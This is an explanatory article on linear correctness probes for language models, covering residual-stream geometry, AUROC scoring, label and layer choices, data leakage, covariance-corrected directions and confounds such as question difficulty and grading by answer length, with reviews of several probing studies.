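# Linear probes for model correctness, and how to test whether the residual-stream dimensions they use are causally necessary

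## What a correctness probe is and what it can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. The network stays frozen, and the probe reads the activations without changing them. A correctness probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. Such probes do much better than chance on many factual questions, in some set-ups before the model has produced the first word of its answer.

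Language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, so a probe that flags likely errors with little compute would be useful even if nobody understood why it worked. Probes also raise a scientific question that is harder to answer. If a model's activations differ between right and wrong answers, its later computation may depend on that difference, or the difference may be a by-product that only the probe uses.

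### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. With h(l, t) for the vector at layer l and token t, the rule is:

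h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention update + MLP update

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this rule down to the first layer. The vector at layer 20 is then the token's initial embedding plus forty updates. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding its result, and what it has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it. (Both accounts leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each read.)

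Below, an activation is the value of h at one layer and one token, a list of d numbers. The size d is fixed for a given model. It is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. Much of the work on correctness probes uses models in this range, though the largest models have a larger d.

### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, so that every activation is a point on a plane. Two correct answers have activations at (4, 1) and (1, 4), and two incorrect ones at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Neither coordinate alone separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, because each takes the values 4 and 1 for the correct answers and 3 and 0 for the incorrect ones. The sum of the two coordinates does separate them, since it is 5 for both correct answers and 3 for both incorrect ones. This sum measures how far each point lies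 along the diagonal, which is a direction that mixes the two coordinates equally.

If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the diagonal becomes an axis, and one coordinate captures the whole distinction even though the points haven't moved. A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. On the sheet, one direction gives a line through the origin (rank one), and two independent directions give the whole sheet (rank two). In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a rank-five subspace leaves 4,091 dimensions outside it.

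In theory, the axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that you could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning of its own. If the axes are arbitrary, a feature should contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate, or 1/64 when d = 4,096 (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*).

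Trained models differ from this in that some coordinates hold values up to twenty times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. They ruled out the normalisation step and numerical rounding as causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports their suspicion, because a small model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged coordinates. So a coordinate can stand out because of the training algorithm rather than any connection to correctness.

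Papers often call a coordinate a "dimension". Some call it a "neuron", which can confuse readers because that word also means a unit inside an MLP.

### What a yes-or-no probe reads

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A high score means "probably correct". The weights form a vector w, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along w, so moving the activation any distance at right angles to w doesn't change the score. A linear probe with a yes-or-no label therefore uses exactly one direction, whichever method produced the weights.

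The simplest method is the difference of means. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to get right, then subtracted the average for those it got wrong to get a direction. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction found on trivia questions also worked on other factual questions, but it was nearly useless on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

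A probe's input can be larger than one activation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on a model that runs its layers four times. The probe's input concatenates averaged activations from three layers on each pass, 24,576 numbers in all. The probe still reads a single direction in this larger space.

The phrase "the probe needs only a few dimensions" is ambiguous. It can mean that few of the probe's weights are non-zero, so a probe with twenty non-zero weights out of 4,096 ignores the other 4,076 coordinates. It can also mean that the researchers projected the activations onto a low-dimensional subspace before training the classifier. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning when it reports that correctness occupies two to eight dimensions across 11 models. Neither meaning implies the other. A difference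 of means is a single direction, but it normally has a non-zero weight on every coordinate. A linear classifier trained in an eight-dimensional subspace also has a single direction, which must lie within that subspace.

### Scoring the probe

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

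A probe might score three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would give 1.

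A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off used to turn its scores into verdicts. This probe classifies three of the five answers correctly with a cut-off of 0.5, and four with a cut-off of 0.3. The AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that 83 percent of the probe's verdicts are right.

The score also depends on which pairs are counted. Pairs drawn from a whole dataset can compare easy questions with hard ones, so a probe can do well by recognising easy questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) avoids this by comparing only passing and failing attempts at the same problem. Cho and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

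### From layer probes to correctness probes

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image classifiers and compared these probes to thermometers. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. Later layers cannot add information about the picture that earlier layers lacked, but they put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's score measures only how well a linear classifier can use that information.

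Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a model's own correctness in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. They retrained the whole model along with the added output, so this was not yet a probe in the sense used here, and the training may have produced some of the signal they measured. To check whether the model had only learned which questions are hard for anyone, they took two models trained on different data and looked at questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer, but only by five to seven percentage points.

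Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, studied whether a classifier could use a frozen language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They wrote about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71 to 83 percent, depending on the model. But the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could combine coordinates in ways that no single direction captures. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later returned to Kadavath and colleagues' question, using frozen models and a single direction.

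The main objection to reading too much into these results, which is older than most of them, is that a model may not use what a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the probing of language models for grammar and noted that early work had largely assumed that models do. Experiments that tested this assumption gave conflicting results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical properties from the activations and found that removing an easily readable property did not always hurt the model much.

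### Four claims that need separate evidence

Belinkov's distinction between what a probe finds and what a model uses can be taken further. A study of a correctness signal may be claiming any of the following:

- The signal is readable: a probe predicts the label on cases it was not trained on.
- It is compact: a few coordinates, or a few directions, are enough for that prediction.
- It is sufficient: changing the signal is enough to change the model's behaviour.
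- It is necessary: the behaviour fails once the signal is unavailable.

The third definition is looser than that of Barez and colleagues, who call a component sufficient only if the behaviour occurs when that component alone is active.

A hypothetical model shows how each claim can hold without the next. It has 1,000 coordinates and answers trivia questions, replying "I don't know" to some of them. Suppose first that each coordinate is higher on questions the model will get right, by 6 percent of its standard deviation, and that the coordinates vary independently. A probe that adds up all 1,000 coordinates reaches an AUROC of about 0.9, while a probe on any ten reaches about 0.55. The signal is readable, but it is compact only if one counts directions rather than coordinates, because the sum is a single direction.

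In a modified version of the model, an early layer records in coordinate 17 how well known the question's subject is. The model makes fewer mistakes about well-known subjects, so this one coordinate predicts correctness well. The signal is compact but not sufficient, because no later layer reads the coordinate and overwriting it changes no answer.

Finally, suppose a late layer produces "I don't know" whenever coordinate 17 is low or coordinate 640, which holds a copy, is low. Lowering coordinate 17 on a question about Paris now makes the model decline to answer, so a low value there is sufficient for declining. But coordinate 17 is not necessary, because if it is held at a middling value for every question, the model still declines the obscure ones, where coordinate 640 is still low. The behaviour here is declining to answer, which is different from answering correctly, and a claim of sufficiency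 or necessity means little unless the behaviour is specified.

Real models show similar gaps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe trained only on trials in which the model had picked the wrong candidate from a list. The probe recovered the right candidate 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the information was present even though the model answered wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a probe that detects a corrupted value earlier in a calculation. Replacing the corrupted value cut the share of cases in which the probe fired from nearly all to about a third, without a matching gain in accuracy. The paper therefore claims "decodability, not causation".

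Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used interventions to test whether a model relies on the features a truth probe reads. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge statements true or false under an instruction to deceive, and split a published truth probe into learned features, each with its own direction. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups was much smaller, 12 percent against 8.5. The features that mattered only to the probe still had more effect than random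 ones, so the probe's direction had some relevance to the model, but it was a poor guide to which parts of the signal the model used.

Cho and colleagues make the strongest claim of this group, that their correctness direction is both sufficient and necessary. As evidence of sufficiency, they report that steering, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, shifted one model's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points. As evidence of necessity, they report that detection fell to chance once they had erased the subspace. But detection measures the probe's performance. Necessity, as defined above, also requires that the model itself does worse at something without the subspace, which a probe's AUROC cannot show.

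## Collecting labels and training the probe

To train a correctness probe, researchers must choose what counts as correct, which token and layer to take activations from, how to split the data, and how to fit the weights. Each choice can change the direction the probe learns, and therefore what a later experiment removes when it deletes that direction.

### What counts as correct

Researchers can label each question by whether the model answers it correctly. They give the model the question, save an activation, let the model answer, and compare the answer with a reference. For code, they can run tests instead. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, labelled 444 programming tasks by whether the first program from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed its unit tests. These labels depend on the model and the prompt as well as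 the question, so the same question can get different labels with a different model or prompt. A probe trained on activations from before the answer learns to predict which questions this model tends to get right. It can use any feature that distinguishes those questions, including how hard they are for everyone.

The labels also depend on the grading rules. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as incorrect. Di Cicco cut off each program at 1,024 tokens, so a correct solution longer than that would probably count as a failure.

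Researchers can also supply the answer themselves. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces how knowledge passes from a model's training data to its outputs, uses two examples per question for its probes, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own mistakes when there are any. Because every question appears once in each class, the probe can't separate the classes by how easy the question is, and has to use the relation between the question and the answer.

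When the label marks a text as true or false, other properties of the text can also predict the label. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". For its statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text, so a probe could score well by detecting how likely the text was. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gave "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". In a training set with both kinds of statement, likelihood is a poor predictor of the label.

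A probe trained on supplied answers can be useful on the model's own answers, although it does not measure whether the model would have given the right answer on its own. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on short factual statements scored 20 answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B for each TriviaQA question, and the scores helped filter out false answers.

A single answer is a noisy label when the model samples its words at random. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, therefore drew K answers to each question and took the share that were right:

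success rate = (number of correct answers) / K

The researchers used 50 answers per question for small Qwen models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, which takes more compute to run. The standard error of the success rate can reach 0.22 with 5 answers, compared with 0.07 with 50. They trained the probe as a regression to predict the success rate and scored it by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the predicted and measured success rates rank the questions.

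They also turned several answers into one yes-or-no label, either by majority vote or by checking whether at least one answer was right. The two methods can give different labels. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67 percent of the time, but three or more succeed only 6 percent of the time. The problem would usually count as a success under the at-least-one rule and as a failure under majority vote.

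### Which token to read

At the last token of the question, the activation contains no information from the text of the answer, because the model has not written any of it, but it may encode what the model will write next. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this position is one linear map away from the scores for the answer's first token. A probe in a late layer could therefore detect that the model is about to write "I", as in "I don't know".

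In a chat model, a few fixed tokens follow the question to mark the start of the reply. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each of these positions, and the best one varied with the model and dataset, from the final token to the fourth before it.

A probe has more information when it reads activations during the model's reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe used activations from the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Among 412 attempts that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The interval for this gain is wide, from 0.13 to 0.37, because only 45 of those attempts ended in a wrong answer.

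The natural place to read activations after the answer is the last token of the whole text, which *LUMOS* uses. Marks and Tegmark looked for the position experimentally. They saved Llama-2-13B's activations on a true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then inserted them one at a time into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. The model's true-or-false output shifted when they replaced activations at the city name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, or the very end of the prompt. They trained their probes on the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by the word itself, such as all those ending in "China".

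### Which layer to read

Researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the best. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer, and tested every second layer of their smaller models and every fourth layer of their larger ones. Scores were low in early layers and levelled off around the middle. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

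The best of many probes will look better than it is, because it scored highest partly by luck. A 28-layer model with five candidate positions and eight penalty strengths gives 1,120 probes. The probe therefore has to be chosen on validation data and scored on a separate test set. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues selected scored about as well on the test set as on the validation set. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, a much smaller set of harder problems, the AUROC fell from 0.867 on validation to 0.679 on test. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.921 to 0.629. Luck in selection probably cannot explain all of the GSM8K drop, since the validation and test sets each contained about 80 failures.

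With only 444 tasks, Di Cicco could not spare a large validation set and used nested cross-validation. The steps were:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks as a test set.
2. Divide the remaining tasks into five parts. For each layer and penalty strength, train on four parts and score on the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Retrain the best combination on all the remaining tasks and score it once on the test set.
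4. Repeat with 50 different random test sets and average the scores.

The average AUROC was 0.881. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 rounds, layer 29 in 13, and layers 31 to 36 in the other 21. Average validation scores for these eight layers differed by only 0.005, which is too little to single out layer 30 as the place where the model stores correctness or as the only layer worth ablating.

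### Keeping related examples together

If a dataset holds 20 sampled answers to each question and a researcher assigns the answers to training and test sets at random, nearly every test question will also appear in training. A probe can then learn to recognise individual questions that the model usually fails, such as one about a minor Olympic event, and predict failure without learning any general signal of correctness, so its test score will be too high.

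The remedy is to put all the examples from a question in either the training set or the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with activations from many tokens of the same reasoning chain, which are very similar, so its probes never score activations from a chain they were trained on. In the paired design of *LUMOS*, the right and wrong answers to a question should go in the same set. Di Cicco avoided the problem by using one attempt per task.

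Preprocessing can leak information in the same way. Researchers often standardise each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, and sometimes compress the activations, before fitting the probe. They should compute the means and variances, and fit the compression, using the training set alone.

### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression turns the linear score into a probability:

P(correct | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

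Write pᵢ for this probability on example i and yᵢ for its label, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training finds the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term, the L2 penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Correctness probes need this penalty because they often have more coordinates than examples. Di Cicco had 2,560 coordinates and about 355 training tasks. With so many more coordinates than examples, some set of weights will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

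The difference of means needs no optimisation. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the averages of the correct and incorrect classes:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖, where m is the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₀

This method ignores how the activations vary within each class. To see what that costs, write δ for μ₁ − μ₀ and suppose that both classes have the same covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Along a direction w, the class averages are w·δ apart, and the variance within each class is wᵀSw. The best direction makes the squared gap as large as possible relative to the variance:

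(w·δ)² / (wᵀSw)

Now substitute u = S^(1/2) w. The ratio becomes (u·S^(−1/2)δ)² / ‖u‖². It is largest when u points the same way as S^(−1/2)δ, which means that

w = S⁻¹δ = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

up to a scale factor. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, this direction also has the highest AUROC. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the formula: AUROC = Φ(r/√2), where r is the gap divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression arrives at the same direction if the classes are normal with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. The plain difference of means is the best direction when S is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that all coordinates vary equally and independently.

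For example, suppose that correct answers raise coordinate 1 by one unit on average and leave coordinate 2 unchanged. Both have a variance of 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), which uses only coordinate 1 and has an AUROC of 0.76. The best weights are S⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22), with an AUROC of 0.88. Coordinate 2 doesn't predict correctness by itself, but it shares most of its noise with coordinate 1, so subtracting it removes that noise and improves the probe. Anyone who chose coordinates to ablate by the size of their weights would therefore pick coordinate 2 as well.

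Real activations have correlations of this kind. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B activations from ten truthfulness datasets and tried to predict each probe's AUROC on the other datasets. A similarity measure that used the full covariance predicted it with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for a version that used only the variance of each coordinate.

But the correction is hard to estimate, because for 4,096 coordinates S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the difference of means has only 4,096. A correction fitted to the noise in one set of questions may also be wrong for another. Marks and Tegmark applied it only when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

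### Predicting success on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used own-answer labels and a difference of means without covariance correction. They tested six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B, and a Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. Each model answered open-ended questions after three worked examples, and the researchers always took the most likely next token to keep sampling noise out of the labels. They excluded multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses would have been labeled "correct".

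They trained each probe on TriviaQA and tested it, unchanged, on five other datasets. Three covered narrow factual topics: the country a city lies in, the birth year of a notable person, and the winner of an Olympic event. The other two were simple arithmetic and GSM8K. For comparison, they trained a classifier on an outside model's numerical summary of the question text, and they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

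| Test set | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe's advantage appeared on new topics, where it led the better of the two alternatives by 7 to 22 points on cities and by 6 to 12 points on notable people. On medals, its lead was small for most models, and the text classifier did better for Qwen. Llama 70B's stated confidence also predicted correctness better than the probe on simple arithmetic, at 0.913 against 0.835.

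The probe needed little data. About 160 questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of 48,540.

Different datasets can yield different directions, even though the probe trained on trivia transfers. When the researchers trained a separate probe on each of the smaller sets, most of the directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. The directions for cities and notable people were among the exceptions, and both were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. The authors conclude that some of these directions reflect features that happen to correlate with correct answers in one dataset.

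The choice of layer mattered a good deal for simple arithmetic, where the probe on Llama 70B scored 0.835 at layer 76, the best layer for trivia, and 0.979 at layer 32. But changing the layer did not fix the failure on GSM8K, where even the best layer for each model gave only 0.55 to 0.68. The prompt may matter more. The models solved just 11 to 44 percent of the GSM8K problems, whereas a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69 percent in the experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues. The short worked examples probably led the models to answer with little or no reasoning, so the labels would reflect success under unusual conditions.

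Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. Their activations on those questions lay at the low end of the correctness direction, below those for ordinary wrong answers. This is partly because these replies were labelled incorrect and so helped to define the direction. But the labels treated all incorrect answers alike, so they did not require the "I don't know" replies to score lowest. The authors suggest that the direction may measure confidence. Some individual cases fit this reading. For example, among Mistral 7B's correct answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The evidence is limited to plots and examples, and the researchers did not test whether changing activations along the direction would make the model decline more often.

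### Predicting success on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, again using activations from before the model began to answer. Probes trained and tested on GSM8K reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77. Probes trained on MATH reached 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of seven model settings, and 0.52 for the seventh, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Probes can therefore predict success on school mathematics to some degree, even though a direction learned from trivia does not. On programming problems, the AUROC was about 0.9 for two Qwen coding models and about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B.

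GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons before it answers. In the paper, raising the setting from low to high increased accuracy on MATH from 86.6 to 92.0 percent but lowered the linear probe's average AUROC over three test sets from 0.78 to 0.64. At the high setting, a small neural network with one hidden layer reached 0.76 from the same kind of activation. The authors infer that the signal is still present but has become less linearly separable.

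The individual test sets do not support that inference well:

| Test set | Questions | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

At the high setting, the linear probe beat the neural network on both of the large sets. The network's higher average (0.76, against 0.64 for the linear probe) comes entirely from AIME 2025, where the model got 28 problems right and 2 wrong. This gives 56 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, of which the linear probe ordered 21 correctly and the network 48. The difference in the averages therefore depends on how each probe ranked those two wrong answers.

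There is better evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict by any method. On 2,975 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at low effort to 0.735 and then 0.691 as reasoning effort increased. When the target was the success rate, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true ranking fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. Part of this decline may come from the labels. When a model solves most problems, there are few failures to train on, and a success rate based on five attempts barely distinguishes one mostly solved problem from another.

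AIME also distorts a comparison between labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 when the label came from a single most-likely answer and 0.76 when it came from a majority vote. On MATH alone, the AUROCs were 0.837 and 0.838.

The researchers then used their probes to send each problem to one of five models or settings. For each candidate, the router subtracts a penalty for cost from the probe's estimate of success, and the highest result wins:

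choose the model i with the largest p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of success, ĉᵢ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight given to cost. On MATH, the router reached 92.1 percent accuracy for $12.56, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort reached 92.0 percent for $40.00, which gives the paper's headline saving of about 70 percent. Most of that saving is available without a probe, since GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort reached 91.4 percent for $11.78. The router's benefit over medium effort is modest. One setting reached 91.7 percent for $10.35, about 12 percent cheaper. With no weight on cost, the router reached 93.0 percent for $28.37, one percentage point above the best single model. On GSM8K, sending every problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about as accurate as any version of the router and as cheap as nearly all of them.

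### Arithmetic and the limits of one direction

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied sums of two three-digit numbers in Gemma 2 2B. They trained probes on the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes its result, to predict the first digit of that result. The simplest probe, a linear regression that predicted the digit as a number and rounded it, failed at every layer. A small neural network reached about 92 percent accuracy in the last layers, as did a circular probe, which projects the activation onto two directions and reads the digit from the angle.

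Linear methods can still recover the digit. A logistic probe with one linear score for each of the ten digits matched the circular probe and the network. The regression failed because it requires the digits to lie in order along a single line. In Gemma they lie roughly on a circle, and projecting a circle onto a line puts digits from opposite sides in the same place.

The same methods recovered the first digit of the true sum with over 90 percent accuracy, although many of the model's answers in this dataset were wrong. To predict errors, the researchers compared a probe for the model's digit with a probe for the true digit and flagged disagreements. They also trained a neural network to predict correctness directly. Most of these detectors exceeded 90 percent accuracy on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without retraining, they reached about 85 percent on sums inside worked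 solutions to GSM8K-style problems. The best detector from a related set of sums reached 72 percent when the model reasoned in free text.

Gemma gets only about 1 percent of these sums wrong, so a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is far from typical. Over 10,000 sums, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on each class would catch about 99 of 104 errors and raise about 495 false alarms. In a test on 685 steps of worked solutions, which also included many errors, the detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 21 of the errors, and most wordings of the request left all 22 correct steps intact.

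Sun and colleagues did not test a single linear classifier for correctness, and there is reason to think one might struggle. Suppose the activation represents the model's digit and the true digit separately, so that a linear score has the form f(model's digit) + g(true digit). In two correct cases, the model's digit and the true digit are 3 and 3, or 7 and 7. In two incorrect cases, they are 3 and 7, or 7 and 3. The scores of each pair of cases add up to f(3) + g(3) + f(7) + g(7), so no choice of f and g can score both correct cases above both incorrect ones. A correctness signal of this form depends on whether two quantities match, and deleting any single direction from the activation could leave most of the signal intact.

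## Checking what the probe is really reading

A probe can predict correctness without using anything specific to the model's own answer. Hard questions, long answers and low-probability wording are all associated with mistakes, and they also affect the activations. Errors in building the dataset can inflate the probe's score further. If a probe mostly detects how hard a question is, ablating its direction tests whether the model uses difficulty and provides little evidence about whether it uses a signal of correctness.

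### Features of the question

A question's topic and format predict whether a model will answer it correctly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways this inflates probe scores. Llama-3-8B's success on a set of short factual questions varied so much between topics that a classifier could do well by recognising the topic. A model can also answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, which rarely happens with open questions. Answer keys can be incomplete too. If a key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn to expect errors on questions of that kind.

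The basic test is to train a second classifier on the question alone, with the same training and test sets, and subtract its score:

model's own contribution ≈ score with activations − score with question features only

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a version of this test, in which a question-text classifier beat most of their probes on TriviaQA.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei trained four such classifiers and subtracted the best one's accuracy from the probe's. One classifier used the words of the question, another used numerical features of its text, a third added the topic to those features, and the last used all of these plus a label for how well known the fact was. On Kazei's 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best classifier by only 2.4 percentage points, and on the obscure questions alone it trailed the best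 classifier by 2.5 points. Both differences were within the variation between test folds. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points, two to six times the Qwen probe's lead on the same sets.

Many datasets confuse questions the model gets wrong with questions about events after its training data ends. If the other questions in the dataset are easy ones about the past, a mention of 2025 is enough to predict failure. To separate the two labels, Kazei added 153 questions about earlier but little-known facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, and Qwen got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei also points out that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four classifiers, so a lead of a point or two can arise by chance.

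Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty fixed, but it works only for probes that read at least part of the answer. A probe that reads only the question gives both answers the same score, so researchers have to use question-only classifiers or compare models instead, as Kadavath and colleagues did with questions that only one of two models could answer.

### Answer length and grading

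Some grading rules make correctness depend on answer length. ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and studies often mark an answer correct if it scores at least 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is the city of Paris" has only one matching word out of nine, so it scores 2 × (1/9 × 1) / (1/9 + 1) = 0.2 and counts as wrong. Any detector that responds to length will then appear to detect errors.

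*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect on detectors that need no training labels, such as perplexity, which is based on the probability the model gave its own words. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 when another language model judged the answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9 percent drop because it divides by the lower score; relative to the ROUGE score, the drop is 31 percent. Simple rules based on answer length did about as well as some more complex detectors.

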